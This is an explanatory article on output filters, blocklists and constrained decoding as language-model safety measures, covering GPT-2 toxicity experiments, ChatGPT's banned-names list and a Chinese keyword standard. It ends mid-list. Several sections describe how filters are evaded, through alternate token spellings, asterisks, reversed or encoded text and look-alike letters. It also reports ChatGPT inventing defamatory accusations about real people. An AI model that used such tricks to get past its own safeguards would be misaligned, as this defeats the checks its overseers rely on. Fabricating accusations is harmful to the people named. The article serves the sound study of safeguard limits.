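# Output filters and constrained decoding as safety guarantees for language models

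## How a filter gives an output probability zero

An output filter is a program that checks what a language model has written and blocks some of it from reaching the user. Constrained decoding limits the model's choices as it generates text, so that the finished text always falls within a set the developer defined in advance. Companies rely on both as safety measures, in addition to any safety training the model has had. The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words or strings that may not appear in the output. The most elaborate are output classifiers, trained models that score a text for harm and block it if the score is above some threshold.

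Output filters and constrained decoding can make an output impossible, which training cannot do. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes dangerous answers less likely, but a filter that blocks a particular string gives that string a probability of exactly zero, whatever the user types. Such guarantees are rare in machine learning, and they are easy to overrate. The zero applies only to outputs that the filter's definition forbids, so a harmful output that the definition misses is as possible as before.

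### From scores to the probability of a reply

A language model generates text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

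*On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) uses the unfinished sentence "a man is walking his" as an example. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, "dog", "cat" and "Tuesday", with scores of 5, 2 and −10, the exponentials of those scores would be about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.000045. Dividing each by their sum gives "dog" a probability of 0.953, "cat" 0.047 and "Tuesday" about 0.0000003. No finite score could make the probability of "Tuesday" exactly zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive.

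The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a reply's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the model then ends the text with probability 0.8, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0008. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) represents all the possible replies to a prompt as a tree. Each node has one branch for every token in the vocabulary, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete reply. Softmax gives every branch a positive probability, and a product of positive numbers is positive, so every reply in the tree has a positive probability.

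A softmax model gives some probability to every token sequence, including those absent from its training data. The same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways, but the training data contain only the standard one. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds of token sequences that spell the short string "Hello, world".

A token can get probability zero without a content filter. Many systems do not sample from the full softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Computers also round extremely small numbers down to zero. These zeros depend on a token's rank or probability, not on its content, so a harmful word keeps a nonzero probability when the prompt makes it likely.

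### Why more training does not produce a zero

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training cannot replace the filter. Suppose a developer wants a model never to write the token "bad". The developer generates many texts with the model, deletes those that contain "bad", and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the rest. This makes the token rarer, but fine-tuning only adjusts the model's internal numbers, which changes the scores, and softmax turns any finite score into a positive probability. So every output that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible afterwards. In symbols, if a is the original model and a′ the fine-tuned one, a(y) > 0 implies a′(y) > 0 for every output y.

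Kim and colleagues explicitly apply the argument to PPO and DPO, two standard methods for training a model on human preferences. They add that the recipe is poor even for approximate avoidance, because the model sees only texts without "bad" and never an explicit example of what to avoid. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls such training "support-preserving". The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability.

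A small but nonzero probability of a harmful output matters in practice if the model is sampled often enough for that output to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single greedy reply per request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A judge model labelled the replies, and its errors may somewhat inflate the higher figures, since one reply wrongly labelled harmful is enough to count a request. But judge error probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

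The probability of a harmful reply also varies greatly with the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues estimate that the model Phi-4 would reply harmfully to one request with a probability of 5 in a trillion, but to the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings with a probability of 1.5 in a thousand. A developer therefore can't assume that a low estimate for one wording applies to others.

Testing also cannot establish that the probability of a harmful output is zero. If a developer draws 10,000 replies to a prompt and finds none harmful, the standard confidence interval that Nazeri and colleagues use puts the true rate of harmful replies between zero and about 0.00053, at 99% confidence. More samples lower the upper bound, but it never reaches zero.

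### The filter rule and the filtered distribution

A filter gets its zero by a different route. Its core is a yes/no test on outputs, the filter rule b, with b(y) = 1 if output y may go out and b(y) = 0 if it may not. Kim and colleagues state what it means for a system to obey the rule: if p(y) is the probability that the system releases y, then

p(y) > 0 implies b(y) = 1.

This is the guarantee, and everything that a filter can promise with certainty is in that line. Many systems would satisfy it, including a useless one that gives the same permitted sentence in answer to everything. One therefore also wants the filtered system to stay as close as possible to the original model, and there is a single best way to do that:

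g(y) = a(y)b(y)/Z.

Here a(y) is the probability that the original model gives to y for the prompt. Multiplying by b(y) leaves the probabilities of permitted outputs unchanged and sets those of forbidden outputs to zero. The remaining probabilities sum to less than 1, so dividing them by their total, Z, makes them sum to 1 again. Z is also the probability that an unfiltered reply would have passed the test. Kim and colleagues show that, of all distributions that obey the rule, g is the closest to a as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It also preserves the odds between permitted outputs. In their example, if the original model makes the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times as probable as the sentence that they were first cultivated in Africa, and both pass the filter, the ratio is still 100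 afterwards.

### Three means of enforcement

The formula describes a distribution but doesn't provide a procedure for producing text. The three common procedures all guarantee that forbidden outputs have probability zero, but they differ in how much computation they need and how they affect the permitted outputs.

Masking sets the probability of individual tokens to zero before each draw and rescales the others. With "cat" masked in the example above, nearly all of its 0.047 goes to "dog". Constrained decoding uses masking at every step to make the whole text follow a rule. To decide which tokens to mask, the program checks whether the text could still be completed in a permitted way after each one. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for constraining generated code, uses the toy task of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. If the model has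 written "1+2", the program forbids another plus sign because it would make the even number 2 a complete term. It allows the digit 2 because the text could still become "1+221".

Masking has two problems. First, the same word can be written with different tokens. Kim and colleagues note that the model Gemma-2B can write "amazing" as one token or as "ama" followed by "zing", so masking the single token doesn't prevent the word. Second, masking generally doesn't produce g, because it acts only when a banned word is about to be written and leaves the words leading up to it as likely as before.

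Rejection sampling works on whole outputs. The program lets the model finish a reply, applies b, discards the reply if it fails and tries again until one passes. This produces exactly g and takes 1/Z attempts on average. Kim and colleagues asked Gemma-2B for texts of 30 tokens that had to contain the string "amazing"; about 0.0023 of the texts qualified, or one in 435. By training a second model to propose better candidates, they raised the share to 0.416. They kept the final check, so the guarantee still held, but the results departed slightly from g. Some departure is usually unavoidable, since they also prove that, on a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient token-by-token model can match g in every case. A safety filter rarely needs many attempts on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything passes, but it needs more on the prompts that matter most, where most of what the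 model would write is forbidden.

The third method replaces a blocked reply with a fixed refusal. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a function that returns the text unchanged if it belongs to the permitted set and otherwise returns another permitted text, such as "I am unable to answer". This method needs only one run of the model. The resulting distribution is again not g, because permitted replies keep their original probability and all the blocked probability moves to the refusal.

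A toy case shows the difference. Suppose that a model has four possible replies to some prompt, and the filter blocks the second.

| Reply | Original model, a | Filter rule, b | Rejection sampling, g | Refusal instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.15 | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| "I am unable to answer" | – | 1 | – | 0.20 |

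The zeros in the second row do not depend on how clever the prompt was or how badly the model behaves, which is the main attraction of the approach. They hold only if the program tests every output that leaves the system, the refusal itself passes the test, and the code that computes b is correct. Engineers call a filter or decoder sound if it never releases anything that its stated constraint forbids. Nagy and colleagues prove that constrained decoding is sound as long as the check on the finished text is sound. Mistakes in the step-by-step look-ahead can waste time or throw away good text, but they cannot let forbidden text through.

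### The rule and the harm it stands for

Developers write b to capture a judgement about harm. Let H(x, y) = 1 if output y is harmful in context x, and 0 if it is not. Dutt and colleagues define harm in this way, as a property of a prompt and a response together, and so do Angell and colleagues. The filter produces a false negative when it lets through a harmful output (b = 1, H = 1) and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one (b = 0, H = 0).

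Suppose the fourth reply in the table is harmful but the filter allows it. If the filter replaces blocked replies with refusals, the fourth reply keeps its probability of 0.05. Rejection sampling raises it to 0.0625 by redistributing the blocked reply's probability among the others. In general, if a(y) > 0 and b(y) = 1, then g(y) = a(y)/Z, which is at least a(y). The proof that forbidden outputs have probability zero therefore also shows that any harmful output the filter misses keeps a positive probability if the model can produce it.

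Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that if b does not reflect the true requirement, their system will respect b and may still produce undesirable text. In one experiment, they wanted stories with a bad beginning and a happy ending, so they set b to 1 when a sentiment classifier gave the last sentence a score above 0.98. Every story their system released met that condition, but the method guarantees only the score, and whether the ending is actually happy depends on how accurate the classifier is.

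The same reading applies to any source of yes/no verdicts. In the framework of Nazeri and colleagues, the test for harm may be a list of forbidden tokens, a neural network or a human moderator. The mathematics is the same for each, but they differ in how well their verdicts match harm, which the formula for g does not measure.

Some numbers help here. Suppose that a model's replies are harmful with probability 0.001, that the filter catches 99% of that harmful probability, and that blocked replies become refusals. The harmful probability that remains is

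0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Out of a million replies, about 1,000 would have been harmful; the filter stops about 990, and about ten go out. That hundredfold improvement is well worth having, but a service sending a million replies a day would still have a day without a harmful reply only about once in 22,000 days. Angell and colleagues do a similar calculation for a rate of one in a million, which at the same volume still means one harmful output a day on average. They point out that people query language models billions of times daily.

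The zero holds for every prompt, but the figure of 0.00001 relies on the filter catching 99% of harmful replies. That 99% is an average over some collection of replies, and it holds only while the mix of replies stays the same. A fixed rule b misses the same replies every time, so someone who finds one of them can keep asking for it and the filter will never catch it.

### Rules about form and rules about meaning

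How closely b can match H depends partly on the kind of property the rule tests. A syntactic constraint concerns the form of a string, and a program can check it from the characters alone. A semantic constraint concerns what the string means or does. In Glukhov and colleagues' examples, a rule against outputs containing any slur from a given list is syntactic, and a rule against outputs explaining how to do something illegal is semantic.

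Syntactic rules are well suited to guarantees because a few lines of code can determine with certainty whether a listed word occurs in a text. But these rules do not reliably identify harm. An insult may contain no listed word, and a historian can quote a slur without insulting anyone. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a text can satisfy every syntactic rule and still have impermissible content, for instance because the model has written it in a code that the user knows how to reverse.

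A filter can guarantee some constraints on meaning as well as on syntax. In the toy task of Nagy and colleagues, "banana" fails on syntax because it is not a sum, while "2+2" is a valid sum but fails on semantics because its numbers are not odd. A computer can check the second condition as reliably as the first, because integers have an exact meaning. The same researchers enforce type safety in a subset of the programming language TypeScript, which prevents a program from, for example, treating text as a number. No general procedure can check certain other properties of programs, and most of what people mean by harm has no exact definition to check against. An output classifier is an attempt to enforce a semantic constraint under those conditions, but it guarantees only that the score stays below the threshold.

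### An assistant that can only say yes or no

Another obstacle remains regardless of the classifier's quality. For example, a medical assistant might be limited to two answers, "yes" and "no", a set of outputs so simple that a developer can read it in a second. A patient might ask this assistant two questions, the second about warfarin, a drug that thins the blood.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
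| Should I keep these tablets out of my children's reach? | harmless | dangerous |
| Should I take a double dose of warfarin today because I forgot yesterday's? | dangerous | harmless |

A filter that reads only the output must give "yes" a single verdict, but under H "yes" is safe as an answer to one question and dangerous as an answer to the other. If b("yes") = 1, the filter passes the advice to double the dose. If b("yes") = 0, it blocks the good advice about the children and leaves "no", the dangerous answer, as the only reply to that question. The same problem arises for "no", with the two questions swapped. Of the four possible rules, three let a dangerous answer through, and the fourth blocks both words, which is safe but leaves the assistant unable to answer either question. Training the filter better would not help, because its input is the same string in both cases.

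Longer replies include more context, which usually reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examines the companion chatbot Replika and judges each reply against the message before it, because validating someone's feelings may be supportive in an ordinary situation and harmful in a high-risk one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's earlier output classifier could miss replies that looked harmless in isolation, and they introduce a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

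Reading only the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on prompts with their full replies, then withheld the replies at test time. The prompt carried useful information but not enough for a reliable verdict. The paper did not train a classifier on prompts alone, which might have done better. Such a classifier could not do better with the yes/no assistant, because both questions are innocent and the danger lies in the pairing.

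The filter can instead use a rule b(x, y) that takes the prompt as well as the output. For each prompt x, the system filters the model's distribution as before, which guarantees that every reply it can give to x satisfies b(x, y) = 1. With the right medical knowledge built in, such a rule could match H on both questions in the table. But whether a reply is harmful depends on the patient's situation, and the filter has only the part of it that the patient typed. A healthy adult and someone with failing kidneys who did not think to mention them can both ask "Can I take ibuprofen for my headache?", and the filter must treat the reply "yes" the same way for both, although it could harm the second.

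## Banned words in GPT-2 and banned names in ChatGPT

A blocklist shows exactly what it forbids, but it is harder to tell how much harm the listed strings account for. In 2020, researchers measured this for swearwords and slurs in GPT-2. In 2024, ChatGPT users discovered by accident that the chatbot had a blocklist of people's names.

### A list of swearwords for GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 without training it to refuse anything, so it continued whatever text a user gave it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often models like this produced abusive text and tested whether any known remedy stopped them. It took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. It split each sentence in half and had the model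 continue the first half, about 12 tokens on average, for up to 20 tokens.

There were millions of continuations, too many to read, so the researchers scored them with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. By that standard, about 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not.

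For the word filter, they downloaded a public list called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" and set the probability of every word on it to zero during generation. They compared this with four other methods:

- further training on about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores;
- further training on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic, followed by prompts that carry the non-toxic label;
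- vocabulary shifting, which raises the scores of tokens that tend to occur in non-toxic text;
- PPLM, which uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state at each step.

The model continued each prompt 25 times. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts.

| Method | Any toxic continuation, toxic prompts | Any toxic continuation, other prompts | Highest score, toxic prompts | Highest score, other prompts |
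|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 88% | 48% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity labels | 84% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The PPLM row makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. They drew so few because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

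The word filter is the only method in the table that bans anything outright. The others shift the model's scores by finite amounts, so the model can still produce any slur on the list. But the filter was one of the least effective methods for reducing toxic text. It lowered the share of harmless-looking prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

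### How toxic text gets past the list

People can insult, threaten and demean each other in ordinary words, and so can a model trained on their writing. Gehman and colleagues quote part of a document from GPT-2's training data that accuses the "anti White media" of lying and calls media people evil. The quoted part contains no swearwords or slurs, and the document scores 0.61.

A mask also blocks words without changing the earlier text that makes an insult likely. If the model has written "you are such an" and the mask removes a listed insult, the model may well write "idiot" instead. The researchers found 327 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more from every model they tested. Many of these prompts were already toxic. The innocent-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

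A banned word can also get through in an altered spelling. Newspapers often print swearwords with asterisks in place of some letters, and models learn to do the same from them, so a list that contains only the full spelling won't match the censored version.

According to Gehman and colleagues, OpenAI had already filtered GPT-2's training data with a blocklist of Reddit communities and "bad" words. Perspective still rated 4.3% of the resulting documents as toxic.

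All of these figures depend on Perspective, which is only a proxy for the harm predicate H. Three of the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and agreed with Perspective 80% of the time. Its errors are also systematic. Perspective relies heavily on individual words, and detectors of this type overestimate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". Its scores also rise with the likelihood that a text is in African American English.

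These errors affect the word filter's result in two ways. Some of the 43% of prompts that still produced a "toxic" continuation probably produced only a harmless sentence about a gay man, and taking the highest of 25 scores makes such mistakes count for more. The classifier is also highly sensitive to swearwords, so its scores fall when the filter removes them, even if the hostility stays. The small improvement in the table may well overstate how much less harmful the text became.

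### Sentences the list should have let through

The list contains "rape", "swastika" and "sex". Any newspaper might print the following sentences, and all three fail the filter:

- A jury convicted the former coach of rape on Tuesday.
- Vandals painted a swastika on the door of a synagogue.
- The census form asks for each person's age and sex.

If the filter checks finished text and replaces it with a refusal, the reader loses the report. A mask can do more harm by making the report false. Suppose a model is summarising the trial and has written "A jury convicted the former coach of". It gives "rape" a probability of 0.5, "fraud" 0.2, "assault" 0.2 and "murder" 0.1. With "rape" masked, the program divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which makes fraud and assault 0.4 each and murder 0.2. The summary will then falsely report that the coach was convicted of fraud, assault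 or murder.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, put a number on a different cost, the loss of natural wording. Their measure was perplexity, which tells how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A perplexity of 5 means the model was as uncertain about a typical token as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

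The researchers used Llama-2, a much larger model than GPT-2 that Meta released in 2023, and a set of especially difficult prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. They tested a word filter only in combination with their own steering method, which finds a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's internal representations and raises the scores of tokens that keep the text on the non-toxic side. The method adds at most β, a setting that controls its strength, to any token's score, so by itself it can't give a token probability zero.

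| Method | Average highest toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 unchanged | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| Weakest steering (β = 10) | 0.829 | 94.2% | 5.72 |
| Weakest steering and word filter | 0.517 | 49.5% | 14.15 |
| Strongest steering (β = 500) | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |
| Strongest steering and word filter | 0.178 | 8.0% | 19.66 |

At the weakest setting, steering alone hardly changes the toxicity, so the word filter must account for most of the drop from 0.829 to 0.517. That is a far bigger effect than word filtering had on GPT-2. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. On this set, plain Llama-2 scored 0.929 for profanity but only 0.308 for threats and 0.249 for attacks on people's identity, so the toxicity consisted largely of words that a list can catch. For example, one prompt in the paper ends with a complaint that automated voices "don't give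 a", and the steered model completes the phrase with the expected swear word.

The filter also raised perplexity sharply, from 5.72 to 14.15, which means that the probability of a typical token fell from about 0.17 to 0.07. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since a language model assigns a low probability to any polite ending to "don't give a". The increase should be smaller on ordinary prompts, where the filter would block fewer words. Ko and colleagues also attribute some of it to the list itself, because many of the banned words are a normal part of English and a model that cannot use them has trouble writing about some subjects. Strong steering without the filter gave lower toxicity than weak steering with it (0.426 against 0.517), at about half the perplexity. The filter was worthwhile only when added to strong steering, where it reduced the toxic rate from 44.7% to 8.0%.

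Perspective marked some steered outputs as toxic that a reader of the news would not object to. One is a sentence about a musician apologising for having been a "total douchebag", and Ko and colleagues themselves call its toxicity debatable. Another is a crime report that quotes a gang's shouts with asterisks in the swearwords, which a plain word list would miss.

### Banning tokens and banning strings

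A filter can guarantee that a model never writes a listed word only if it blocks every sequence of tokens that spells the word. Gehman and colleagues converted each listed word into one sequence of tokens. During generation, they set the score of any token that would complete one of these sequences to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. But a different sequence of tokens can produce the same characters, as with "amazing" in Gemma-2B, so the reader could still see a banned word.

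Suppose a developer wants to ban the word "toad". In the vocabulary, token 17 is "toad", token 4 is "to" and token 9 is "ad". The standard way to write "toad" is token 17, so the developer masks that token.

1. At the start of a reply, the model gives token 17 a probability of 0.9, token 4 a probability of 0.001, and all other tokens 0.099 between them.
2. The mask removes token 17, and the program divides the remaining probabilities by 0.1. Token 4 rises from 0.001 to 0.01, so the ban has made this detour ten times as likely.
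3. The program draws token 4, and the text reads "to". No rule forbids that.
4. On the next step the program draws token 9. No rule forbids "ad" either.
5. The program converts tokens 4 and 9 into characters, and the user reads "toad".

If the vocabulary also contains "oad" and the single letters, there are six ways to spell the word: toad, to-ad, to-a-d, t-oad, t-o-ad and t-o-a-d. A developer could ban all six sequences, but the number grows quickly with length. A word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ spellings, which is 8 for a four-letter word and 512 for a ten-letter one. Models seldom use the odd spellings unprompted, but a rare leak is still not a zero. (Grammars have a related problem, since their symbols do not line up with tokens either.)

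The solution is to check the characters. Before each draw, the program joins every candidate token to the text so far, converts the result into characters and masks the token if the string "toad" appears. After "to", it masks "ad" and every longer token that begins with "ad". It still allows "a", because the text may become "toast", but after "toa" it masks "d" and every other token that begins with "d". This blocks all six spellings, since each produces the same four characters. If the model continues the user's text, the check also has to include the end of the prompt. Otherwise the model could complete the word by adding "ad" to a prompt that ends in "to".

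Capitals and spaces also affect how GPT-2 tokenizes a word. A space usually belongs to the token that follows it, so "toad" at the start of a text and " toad" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens with different numbers, and "Toad" with a capital letter is different from both. The table shows what each version of the rule does with some short outputs.

| Output | Ban on token 17 | Search for "toad" | Search ignoring capitals | Search ignoring capitals and spaces |
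|---|---|---|---|---|
| toad (token 17) | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| toad (tokens 4 and 9) | passes | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| an ugly toad | passes | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Toad | passes | passes | blocked | blocked |
| t o a d | passes | passes | passes | blocked |
| a toadstool | passes | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| We went to a dance | passes | passes | passes | blocked |

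Each column to the right catches more ways of writing the word, but the rule in the last column also blocks "to a dance", which contains "toad" once the spaces are removed. Matching only whole words would let "toadstool" through, but it would also let through "toads". No column catches "t0ad" with a zero, or a version with a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "o". Each rule is sound with respect to a different definition, and none of these definitions matches what a person would mean by "don't mention toads".

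### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot could not write the name David Mayer. It broke off with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Users soon found other names with the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

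The filter appears to have matched strings. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that a tester's chat failed even when the tester asked for "reyam divad" to be read from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name, so the filter must have caught it in the reply. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, investigated his own case in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). ChatGPT had no trouble with his name if it included his middle initial, or if he had the model write "banana" instead. This suggests that a separate program searched the output for an exact string and that the model itself had no information about the ban.

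Zittrain also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes stopped just before his name and sometimes after a couple of syllables. This can easily happen when a chatbot displays its text as it writes, because a program that searches for "Jonathan Zittrain" finds a match only at the final "n", when the first 16 characters may already be on the screen. The program can prevent this by holding back the end of the text while that text could still become a listed name. With a list this short, the delay would be too small to notice. If the program only cuts the text off afterwards, the user may have read part or all of the forbidden string.

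### Complaints about false accusations

Two of the names belong to men about whom ChatGPT had generated false accusations. In April 2023, Reuters reported that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, might sue OpenAI (*Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content*). ChatGPT had generated a claim that Hood went to prison for bribery in a scandal at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said that he alerted the authorities to the bribes and was never charged (Fortune, 2023). Techdirt reports that about a month after Hood threatened to sue, one of its readers noticed that ChatGPT failed when his name came up. The programmer Simon Willison writes that Hood and OpenAI settled out of court.

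ChatGPT falsely claimed that Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had sexually harassed someone on a trip to Alaska with Georgetown students. Turley has never taught at Georgetown, and the Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited does not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) says that he did not sue and that OpenAI never contacted him. He had assumed the company would correct the error, but he found that ChatGPT had stopped producing his name.

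OpenAI told Zittrain that the block was a patch from early 2023, that it covered a tiny number of names, and that a name could be on the list because of a privacy request or because the model repeatedly generated false claims about the person. This does not confirm the broader conclusion of many commentators that OpenAI blocked everyone who complained. The company also said that it planned to build something more refined. It would not discuss individual cases other than Zittrain's, though it briefly explained David Mayer's to reporters for The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

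| Name | What is publicly known | What OpenAI has said about the case |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue for defamation in April 2023 | Nothing |
| Jonathan Turley | Complained publicly about a false accusation | Nothing |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection regulator who publicised his request to keep his data out of ChatGPT | Nothing |
| David Faber | CNBC news anchor with no known complaint | Nothing |
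| Jonathan Zittrain | Made no complaint or request | Added after a check of some professors' names around 2023 |
| David Mayer | No known complaint, and no certainty about which David Mayer | A tool flagged the name by mistake |

The reason Hood, Turley and Scorza were on the list is an inference from their complaints and the timing. The inference is fairly safe, since all three fit the general grounds that OpenAI gave. Zittrain's case shows that a person could also end up on the list without contacting OpenAI.

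### One string for many people

Blocking names works better against defamation than blocking swearwords does against toxicity. A false statement can damage someone's reputation only if readers know who it is about, and they usually learn that from the name. A filter that always blocks "Brian Hood" therefore prevents most of the harm that worried Hood. It doesn't block descriptions such as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" or prevent the trick with the middle initial.

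The filter also blocks every true statement that contains a banned name. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out, and it crashed when he pressed the point. Turley complains that the company dealt with the error by "erasing the individuals in question". The ban on Hood's name suppresses both the false story that he was guilty in the bribery scandal and the true one that he helped to expose it.

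A ban on a name also applies to everyone who shares it. Reporters and users spent days guessing which David Mayer had caused the trouble. One candidate was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Another was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. According to The New York Times, a Chechen rebel had used the name as an alias, a terrorism watch list included it, and the historian spent his last years with blocked payments and failed travel plans. OpenAI has not said whether his case was connected to ChatGPT's ban. The watch list and ChatGPT's filter both treated a string of characters as if it identified a person. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who entered David Mayer as their own name in ChatGPT's settings, after which the chatbot would not acknowledge it.

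404 Media found that ChatGPT ended the chat if one of the blocked names appeared anywhere in a prompt. The block could therefore interrupt work that had little to do with the person, such as sorting a long list of conference speakers. Anyone who wanted to keep ChatGPT from processing a document could in principle have put one of the names in it.

According to Willison, the names caused problems only in OpenAI's consumer apps, not in its API, the service through which other companies send text to the models and receive replies. A developer who used the same model through the API could still receive any claim it generated about Brian Hood. A filter in ChatGPT also doesn't affect other companies' products. This matters to someone in Turley's position, because the Washington Post had found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated the false accusation against him.

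One advantage of a blocklist over training is that a company can publish the list, and outsiders can check and dispute each entry. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's list, so the public learned what was on it by typing in names until the chatbot stopped. Someone has to choose the entries, whether a group of volunteers compiling rude words, an employee at OpenAI, or a company in China following a national standard that requires keyword lists. Zittrain argues that AI companies should disclose such interventions, since they can reflect social and moral judgements as well as technical ones. He points to Lumen, a public database that has long recorded the changes Google makes to its search results after legal demands.

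OpenAI removed the name David Mayer from the list within days of the first reports. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the name worked again by the Tuesday, but the other five names still produced the error. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT was still blocking Turley's name.

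## China's keyword-library standard for AI services

A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords for an AI company's blocklist. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. A computer can enforce a keyword ban without exception, but under the standard, testers assess the service as a whole by sampling its answers to test questions, and it can pass even if one in ten of those answers is unsafe.

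*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is the full English translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two government bodies issued the original in April 2025, and its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, though Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, notes that such standards become binding in practice when regulators refer to them. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that companies can hardly ignore it, because any service that could shape public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it launches. The standard exists partly to support that filing.

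### What the library must contain

The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The keyword library has to cover the first two groups. One consists of eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading obscenity. The other consists of nine kinds of discrimination. A company needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight and at least 100 for each of the nine, which comes to

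8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500.

The company can distribute the other 7,500 keywords as it likes. The standard contains no list of keywords, so the company chooses its own and does not have to publish them. It should update the library at least once a week, so the strings that a filter blocks can change from week to week.

The remaining 14 risks have no keyword minimum. They include defamation, breaches of privacy, leaks of trade secrets and wrong answers from medical services. This is mostly sensible, because no particular word shows that a medical answer is wrong.

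Keywords come up in three places in the main text:

- **Training data.** Companies must filter all of it before use, with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
- **User input.** Companies must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect illegal or unhealthy input, and must suspend users who keep entering it.
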